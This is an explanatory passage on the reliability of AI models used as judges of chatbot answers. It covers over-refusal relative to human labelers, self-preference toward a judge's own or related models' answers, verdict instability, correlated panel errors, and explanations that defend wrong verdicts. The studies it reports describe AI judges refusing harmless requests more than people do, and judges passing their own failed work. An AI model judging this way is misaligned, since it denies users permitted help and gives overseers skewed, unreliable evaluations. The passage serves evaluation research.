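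These features leave much of the judges' behavior unexplained. They predicted the judges' verdicts with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods trained directly on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but produced at most six features that anyone could describe reliably. A search that finds nothing alarming is therefore only weak evidence that the judge has no hidden preferences.

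The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 on legal and academic questions from Reddit, comparing its preferences with users' votes. On legal questions, users rated automated replies that pointed to outside resources highly, but GPT-5.1 rated them very unfavorably. It also rated advice about calling the police, filing lawsuits or using surveillance technology less favorably than users did. On academic questions, it preferred longer and more formal answers.

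These Reddit results need checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on only about 30% of pairs, well below chance. GPT-5.1 may have preferred the less popular answer most of the time, or a mistake in preparing the data may have swapped the human labels, which would turn 70% agreement, the level on the main dataset, into 30%. If the labels were swapped, both GPT-5.1 and the users disliked the pointers to outside resources. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their original vote counts would show whether the labels were swapped.

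### When a judge refuses more than people would

People generally dislike refusals. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other error, including factual errors. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious reason for a request. Participants preferred full answers in both cases. The refusals they liked best gave general information without usable details, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

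Zheng and colleagues found that six reward models undervalued this kind of partial answer. The study defines such an answer as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything is being withheld. Whether undervaluing it is a mistake depends on the rules, since under a rule that requires openness it could reasonably rank below an honest refusal.

AI judges haven't always been more cautious than people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of answers where human annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should refuse, and its AI judge tended to favor the answer that complied. Among refusals, the judge preferred those that offered help or a solution.

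In contrast, some of the newer judges studied by Wedgwood and colleagues favored answers over refusals less than people did. For potentially sensitive requests, answering instead of refusing gave a response about four points less of an advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people, while the other two judges were close to people. For inappropriate or harmful requests, the advantage was about six points smaller with both Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people. Claude was also the only judge to mark answers down for expressing a personal view without a disclaimer about being an AI.

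These gaps may come from different instructions, since the human preferences came from three collections, each with its own procedures, and the judges worked from a separate prompt. People who know a developer's policies may also be more willing to accept a refusal. Sodhi and colleagues compared a reward model based on ordinary users with one based on experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rubric penalized excessive caution, while the second's favored a short refusal over invented details. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, which limits the comparison, but a judge that favors refusals more than ordinary labelers do could still be closer to what the policy's writers wanted.

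To find out, the evaluator needs pairs where one answer refuses and the other complies, and an expert panel to decide which should win under the written rule. In this invented example, the panel favors the refusal in 50 pairs and the full answer in the other 50:

| | Refusals chosen where the rule favors refusing | Refusals chosen where the rule favors answering | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
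| Labelers | 36 | 4 | 82 |
| Judge J | 47 | 5 | 92 |
| Judge K | 38 | 14 | 74 |

Each judge chooses 52 refusals, 12 more than the labelers. Nearly all of Judge J's extra refusals are correct, so it applies the rule better than the labelers. Most of Judge K's extra refusals are errors, and training on its verdicts would teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests.

Rewording the rule can help a developer find where the extra caution comes from, as it can with a preference for long answers. The developer could tell the judge that the chatbot serves hospital pharmacists and should fully answer questions such as what dose of paracetamol is dangerous. If the judge still prefers refusals, the developer may need a different judge or human labelers for those questions.

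## Judges that favor their own or related models' answers

Human labelers compare answers they didn't write, but an AI judge may have written one of the answers or be closely related to the model that did. Self-preference means favoring such an answer more than its quality justifies. Human labelers may have a slight bias of a similar kind, since someone who uses one chatbot every day might come to like its style. But the failure is mostly new with AI judges.

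Self-preference does the most harm when the two answers come from different models, such as when a developer compares its chatbot with a competitor's or builds training data from several models' answers. In *Constitutional AI*, the same chatbot wrote both responses, so a bias toward that chatbot would have done little to favor one response over the other.

### Measuring it on the same answers

A judge that usually picks its own model's answers may simply have the better model. The evaluator therefore takes pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's model, and checks how often other raters pick that answer:

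excess over people = P(judge picks its own model's answer) − P(people pick that answer)

excess over unrelated judges = P(judge picks its own model's answer) − P(unrelated judges pick that answer)

Here are two invented judges, each with 100 pairs:

| | Judge picks its own | People pick it | Unrelated judges pick it | Excess over people | Excess over unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge R | 80 | 78 | 81 | +2 | −1 |
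| Judge S | 40 | 25 | 30 | +15 | +10 |

Judge R's model writes better answers, while Judge S overrates its own model's weak ones, so the raw win rate wrongly makes Judge R look like the more biased judge. Unrelated judges also rate the answers from Judge S's model higher than people do, so 5 of the 15 points by which Judge S overrates them probably come from a preference that AI judges share, such as one for long answers.

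The raw figures mislead in real data too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models. No judge rated its own answers, so any family preference was for a related model's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available wins and other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But judges from other families gave Qwen answers 54.4% and Yi answers 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges therefore each gave their own family 7.6 points more than judges from other families did.

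Over all four families, the excess ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. It barely changed when the researchers adjusted for blind human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. However, each comparison judge also favored its own family, which left fewer wins for the others. With four families, this inflates the measured excess by a third, so 6.7 points corresponds to about 5 points over a neutral judge. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using comparison judges unrelated to the model behind either answer.

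### Deserved wins and repeated mistakes

Questions with checkable answers show how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, general knowledge and coding. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges and preferred their own answers more often. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in math pairs with exactly one correct answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

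A model that solves most problems would score well on this measure even if it always picked its own answer. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time. So a strong judge can usually be right when it prefers its own answer and still be bad at catching its own errors.

A judge may approve its own wrong answer because it misses the error, rather than because it favors its own work. A model that makes an algebra slip when solving a problem may make the same slip when judging, and would then approve any model's answer that contained it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for both equally often, authorship makes no difference.

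Authorship often made very little difference. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being the better answer, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

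This result does not show that 90% of self-preference is illusory. The measure that Roytburg and colleagues corrected counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as bias, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. Measuring how much more often a judge picks its own answers than other judges pick them already subtracts the mistakes that those judges also make. The control may also have removed some real bias if any of the replacement answers came from the judge's own model family.

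When a judge prefers its own model's wrong answer, the preference label is wrong whatever the cause, but the cause affects the fix. If the model makes the same mistake when answering and when judging, hiding who wrote the answer can't help, though using a different model as the judge might.

### Results from recent judges

The clearest recent result comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The two rank columns below follow from the published win rates and average ranks:

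| Judge | Own answer's win rate in its own ranking | Own answer's rank by this judge | Same answer's rank by the other judges | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
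| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers closer to first than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Both Qwen models' answers usually lost, so win rates alone would not have revealed their bias. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its difference could be at most about one position, and it was almost that large. The table therefore can't show whether Opus is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol or its answers just ranked too high for a larger difference to be possible.

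GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers near the top, but its rubric scores for them were 0.75 points lower than the other judges' on a five-point scale. It may score all answers strictly. In simulated consultations with patients, the average rank difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so all of these comparisons are with other AI judges, and a judge that disagrees with the others could sometimes be right.

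In the study, judges also seemed to favor their relatives' answers almost as much as their own. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes a judge's own answers with its relative's. Combined with the 1.22 figure, it implies that, compared with judges from other families, a judge ranked its own answer roughly 1.4 positions closer to first and its relative's roughly 1.2. Replacing a judge with its relative would therefore probably remove very little of the bias.

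Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of both people and control judges. They tested twelve pairings of a judge with its own or a related model, and in nine the judge picked that model's answers 5.2 to 11.0 points more often than the comparison raters did. The largest gap was for GPT-5 judging answers by the much older GPT-4. But Llama 3.3 70B picked its own answers 3.2 points less often than the comparison raters, and GPT-4o-mini picked its own 10.0 points more often and GPT-4's 7.0 points less often.

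Length may explain part of that last contrast. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average in all six languages other than English, while GPT-4 wrote the shortest in English. A judge with an unusually strong preference for long answers would produce the same pattern even if authorship didn't affect its choices. Such a preference can't explain GPT-5's 11 points, because they were for GPT-4's short English answers.

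In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. This compares GPT-5.1 only with people, so the gap includes any preference that GPT-5.1 shares with unrelated AI judges. In about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, one answer fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request and the other refused it. GPT-5.1 gave less credit than people did for fulfilling such requests, which would explain part of the gap if the OpenAI answers were the refusals.

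### Does a precise rubric prevent it?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether an answer met one criterion at a time. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an answer on a criterion it had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

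On instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most of these ratios were too close to 1 to rule out chance. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly, which is how developers usually collect preference labels.

The most extreme result came from coding tests, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Strong models make subtler mistakes, so Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how hard they were to judge and repeated the analysis within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so it rarely passed other models' failures, which partly explains the large ratio. When judging its own code, it may also have repeated the reasoning that produced the mistake.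 Developers can avoid this problem by running the tests instead of asking a judge to predict the results.

Judges have more room to favor their own answers when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about following instructions. GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points higher than a panel of judges did on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for its general leniency. Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average excess of 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and 1.7 for safety. A precise rubric probably helps, but the coding result shows that it doesn't eliminate self-preference.

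### Four possible causes

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models that were better at recognizing their own text also preferred it more strongly, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). When Roytburg and colleagues retested that setup with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favored their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another AI judge's ratings.

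Pombal and colleagues found better evidence that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. On the coding tests, nine open judges had an overall ratio of 1.88 for their own answers when they recognized them and 0.72 when they didn't. But the causation could run the other way, if judges are more likely to label an answer as their own when they rate it highly.

Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and others that attributed self-preference to judges favoring text with low perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model gives high probability to each successive word. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave each word in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to words in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect in their statistical model by 61%.

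Awuni and colleagues warn against reading that as the share caused by familiarity, since an answer could be both predictable and good. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the answers each judge found most predictable, open judges still had a ratio of 1.48 on coding, but just 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiarity might therefore explain most of the bias in health conversations and much less of it in code.

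Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. All ten then rated the choices without being told which model had made them. After adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found no self-preference in the eight judges they analyzed. They excluded the other two, which gave nearly everything the same score.

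The researchers count this result against the familiarity explanation, because each model made recognizable choices that should have seemed familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so none had wording of its own to prefer. The result is therefore just as consistent with familiar wording causing the bias. Individual judges also varied a lot, so an average near zero could hide opposite biases that cancel out.

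Related models usually learn from much of the same text, which could lead them to write and judge in similar ways. Pombal and colleagues cite work by Li and others showing that judges can favor models trained on text that the judges generated. A judge's "family" would then extend beyond models from the same developer. This is hard to test from outside because developers rarely publish their training data.

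**Shared standards of quality.** A developer might train a model to answer the question first and keep warnings short. That model would write the short painkiller answer, and as a judge it would pick the short answer too, whoever wrote it. The written rules might even set the same standard. In the medical study, the average difference was 1.26 positions when judges ranked answers without a rubric, so the bias didn't depend on a rubric rewarding a particular style. To test for a shared standard, the evaluator could have people write answers that follow the judge model's conventions. If the judge favors those answers just as much, it is probably applying a standard rather than favoring its own text.

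### Repairs and what they leave behind

Hiding authorship is easy and worth doing, but most of the bias remains. The judges in the medical study weren't told who had written the answers. On a subset of 200 questions, revealing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Judges gave scores 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the first label, regardless of who had made the selection. Telling a model that an answer is its own may have a stronger effect than giving a product name, because the model might not connect the name with itself. Developers should check that their prompts don't reveal that an answer is the judge's own, especially when a model reviews its own drafts.

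Asking the judge to reason first is a less reliable fix. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who used other models' wrong answers as a comparison, found that reasoning had mixed effects and often made Qwen models more biased. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

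Using a judge from another developer removes the direct conflict of interest, as long as the judge isn't related to the model that wrote either answer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. The outside judge also has its own preferences for length, tone or refusals, and may be less accurate, so the developer should repeat the earlier checks on it.

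Mixed panels reduce self-preference. On the coding tests, a majority vote of judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2. On the simpler instructions, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate members matter more than variety in a panel. However, the analysis they cite predicts the average self-preference of individual members, not of the panel as a whole, and more accurate judges had more of it, so the analysis doesn't show which panels work best.

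A panel should include judges related to both of the models being compared, or to neither. Including relatives of both won't cancel the bias completely, because some model families favor themselves more than others. If a developer averaged the verdicts of Awuni and colleagues' four judges, Gemma's 8.4-point excess would fall to about 2.1 points and Llama's 3.4-point excess to about 0.9, leaving Gemma with an advantage of a little over one point in comparisons with Llama. A panel also doesn't remove mistakes that unrelated judges share.

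Statistical correction can reduce the bias without new verdicts. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust model ratings based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The training pulled the judges' ratings toward their average. Before the correction, judges rated their own models between 21% below and 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterward, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But as Zhang and colleagues warn, pulling ratings toward the average can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

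A developer could correct individual preference labels with the kind of regression used for length, adding a term marking which answers the judge wrote. The regression also needs verdicts from people or unrelated judges, because otherwise it can't separate self-preference from the judge writing better answers.

Like the correction for length, this correction penalizes answers that deserved to win. The developer can find the actual errors by having people label pairs where the judge picked its own model's answer and an unrelated judge picked the other one.

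## Steadier verdicts and shared errors

People who label answers for hours get tired, and their standards drift. An AI judge at fixed settings usually gives the same verdict if it judges the same case again. This consistency is an advantage over human labelers, though its size depends on the test. However, the judge can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

### People judging the same case twice

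In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. When they labeled the same items again two weeks later, they repeated their own label 74.2% of the time on average, ranging from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether an expression referred to anything. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

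Preferences between answers may be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their preferences after three days. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". A labeler who has a settled preference on every pair but slips at random on 20% of verdicts would also repeat 68% of them, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

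People can be more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later with the answers in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. But one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

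*Consistency is Key* cites two earlier studies in which people contradicted themselves more often as the time between their two verdicts grew. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agreement between different people. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. The 0.98 is suspiciously high for sentiment labels, so the annotators may have worked together on the first group, and drifting standards may explain only part of the difference.

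Comparisons of human and AI consistency often ignore the time between repeated labels. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) found that one person's repeated annotations matched less well than a model's, but the person's were months apart and the model's were almost simultaneous. A fairer test would rerun the judge after the same interval, which would also pick up any changes the provider had made to the model.

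### How well judges repeat themselves

A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At 0 it should always choose the most probable next word, and so always give the same verdict on a given prompt. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times each at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means the runs always agree, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

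Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges make the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The table shows how often two runs disagreed on two common tests of chatbots:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Incomplete |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

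These averages combine many stable verdicts with a few very unstable ones. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud servers batch requests and round numbers, but didn't test this.

The instability largely averages out in overall results. With every judge, each chatbot either beat the baseline in all ten runs or lost to it in all ten. But a preference label records only one comparison, so its instability isn't averaged out. A developer could rerun a sample of pairs to see how often the judge's verdict changes, then decide whether to treat the pairs with changing verdicts as near-ties.

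Even the least steady of these AI judges repeated about 90% of its verdicts, while people who judged their cases a second time after days or weeks repeated 68% to 74% of theirs. The AI judges and the people had different cases and different intervals between judgments, but the gap is wide enough that most AI judges at temperature 0 would probably still be steadier than people in a fairer test.

Higher temperatures can remove much of this advantage. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI judges 29 pairs of closely matched answers and ran each comparison 50 times at temperature 1. About 14% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict on the pair. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan describes randomizing the order of the answers between runs, so some of the inconsistency may be due to order. But the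 study also counts wins for answer A as wins for the first position, which makes sense only if the order was fixed.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove every kind of instability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scored how unstable two Qwen judges were on pairs of answers. On hard pairs, the smaller judge's instability score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so random word choice had little to do with its instability.

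Rewording the prompt can change verdicts too. Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, though the test covered only ten questions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a large Qwen judge was steadier. After the researchers changed the output format and told it to reason first, it gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%). It agreed with other judge models only 77% to 90% of the time, so replacing the model changed more verdicts than changing the prompt.

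Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts on their twelve judges and ranked the judges separately for each language and criterion. The same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of 35 cases. A developer who chooses a judge with one prompt and labels with another may not be using the best judge. It's safer to settle on the model version, temperature and exact prompt before testing, and to repeat the tests if any of them changes.

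### The same mistake every time

A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeatability. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score in the study by Norman and colleagues, at 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, yet both had severe position bias. Qwen's kappa with JudgeBench's correct answers was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.977, but had a JudgeBench kappa of 0.841.

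Norman and colleagues recommend running the judge at least three times with caching turned off, because otherwise the system may return a saved verdict. They also recommend checking for position bias before trusting a judge that scores above 0.95.

A little arithmetic shows why repeated verdicts from one judge can't replace verdicts from several people. Suppose three labelers each pick the right answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

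0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Suppose a judge is also right on 75% of pairs, and a developer asks it for a verdict on each pair three times. If it gives the same verdict every time, the two extra verdicts add no information, and the majority is still right on only 75% of pairs.

Running the judge several times on the same pair and taking the majority verdict can help when its verdicts vary, but only on pairs where it is right more than half the time. If it is right in 60% of runs on a pair, a majority of three runs is right 65% of the time. If it is right in 40% of runs, the majority is right 35% of the time. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were needed, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. A developer can use that figure to estimate how many runs it takes to find the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

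The difference also affects training. If labelers mislabel a random 20% of pairs like the painkiller one, the right answers still get 80% of the labels, and more labels make the pattern clearer. But if a judge always picks the wrong answer on such pairs, more labels only train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer more strongly.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Using several different judges could restore some of the independence that repeated runs of one judge lack. How much it restores depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

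Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² / n, so each new judge helps. With ρ = 1, the variance is σ² however many judges vote, just as when one judge repeats itself. Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent judges that would have the same variance:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by pairing each of five small open models with two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. Dividing 10 by 1 + (9 × 0.206), or 2.85, shows that the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

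In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

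Both studies also used pairs from RewardBench, although not the same selection:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
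| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A higher effective vote count doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts. The small models had the least correlated errors in the table but by far the worst accuracy, partly because the scoring counted their tied votes as wrong. The three strong models together were worth only 1.4 effective votes but had the best accuracy. A developer should use effective votes to judge how much extra evidence a panel provides, and choose the panel by its accuracy on trusted labels.

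Using judges from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between strong models and small open ones, at 0.07. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies. Shared preferences could be one cause. Wedgwood and colleagues found that judges from three providers preferred concrete, measurable steps, but did not find this preference in people.

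Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose three judges are each right on 95% of pairs, with independent errors, but 3% of the reference labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, all three judges usually answer correctly and are marked wrong. They would appear to be 92.3% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. That accuracy is close to the measured accuracy of the three strong models, and the correlation is more than half of their 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on their ten small judges and found little change, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

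Mikhailov and colleagues found similar shared errors in preference judgments. Their five best judges agreed more with each other (kappa 0.46) than with people (kappa 0.28). On comparisons where one of the five disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. If all five have the same error rate, this implies an error correlation of (0.69 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.5, so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

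In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label. In 57% of those, they chose a winner where the annotator had called a tie. In some of these comparisons, the annotator may have been wrong and the judges right. Noise in the human labels would also lower the judges' agreement with people without affecting their agreement with each other.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. This comparison favors people because it treated the human majority label as correct, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

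### What to do with a panel's votes

A majority vote often fails to beat the panel's best member. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, a majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, compared with 49.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and adding weaker judges made the result worse. Kohli's panel was 0.2 points better than its best judge on one set of sentence pairs and 6.5 points worse on another. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, the panel beat each of its 21 judge configurations, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

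Finding the best single judge takes trusted labels. A developer without any can still use a panel to avoid relying on one bad judge, but a developer who can get a few hundred labels should compare the panel with each member. More elaborate voting methods probably won't fix a weak panel. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

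Disagreement on a panel can still show which cases people should check. On 1,000 of Kohli's sentence pairs, the judges were unanimous on 319 and wrong on 9.1% of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Having people relabel every split case would cover about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but those cases make up two thirds of the data. It would also miss the other 29 errors, so the developer should have people label a random sample of unanimous verdicts too.

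In Kohli's test, asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Shared errors can also make a comparison between two chatbots look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, an analyst might treat the result as 1,000 independent votes. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, treating votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold. On one type of question, 28% of the simulated comparisons changed from significant to not significant when each pair was counted once. To avoid this problem, the analyst only has to average the votes on each pair before running the test.

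### Good explanations for wrong verdicts

Reading a judge's explanation may not reveal its mistakes, because the explanation usually supports the verdict the judge gave. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people 390 explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the questions or the answers, and asked them which answer each explanation favored. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human label from only 2%.

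So the explanations usually supported the verdict even when the verdict was wrong, and a check for contradictions between explanation and verdict would miss most of these errors. An automatic comparison found that explanations for wrong verdicts covered less of the reasoning that human annotators had written down. But a developer can use this comparison only on pairs that people have already labeled and explained.

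Requiring explanations didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. When judges rated all five criteria in one call, explanations raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.4 points, mostly because three weak judges produced more usable verdicts. Six of the other nine judges did worse with explanations. When judges rated each criterion in a separate call, explanations lowered average macro-F1 by 1.5 points.

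In the painkiller example, a judge might explain that the long answer is safer because it covers liver damage and alcohol. This is a sensible reason, and a reviewer who reads it first may not notice that the answer doesn't address the user's question until the fourth paragraph. Reviewers should compare the answers and record their own verdict before they see the judge's explanation.

### When people disagreed for good reasons

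Steady verdicts are less desirable when labelers disagree because they value different things. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that disagreement between annotators is often plausible variation, which can come from ambiguous cases, uncertain annotators, differences of opinion or questions with several correct answers. If 20% of labelers prefer the long painkiller answer because they think advice about medicine should always carry full warnings, the labels record that view. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80–20 split puts the short answer only about 1.4 points ahead. A judge that always chooses the short answer removes the minority's view from the labels, and training then pushes the scores much further apart.

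Human labels, though, never recorded such views very well. An 80–20 split could mean that a fifth of labelers hold a different view, or that they all prefer the short answer and each picks the other by mistake 20% of the time. Two labelers would agree 68% of the time in both cases, and a developer who collects one label per pair of answers couldn't tell the two cases apart. Taking the majority of several labels reduces the noise but also removes the minority's view.

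Asking the same labelers again can show whether their disagreement comes from settled views or random slips. Labelers with settled views will repeat every verdict, while those who slip at random will agree with themselves only as often as they agree with each other.

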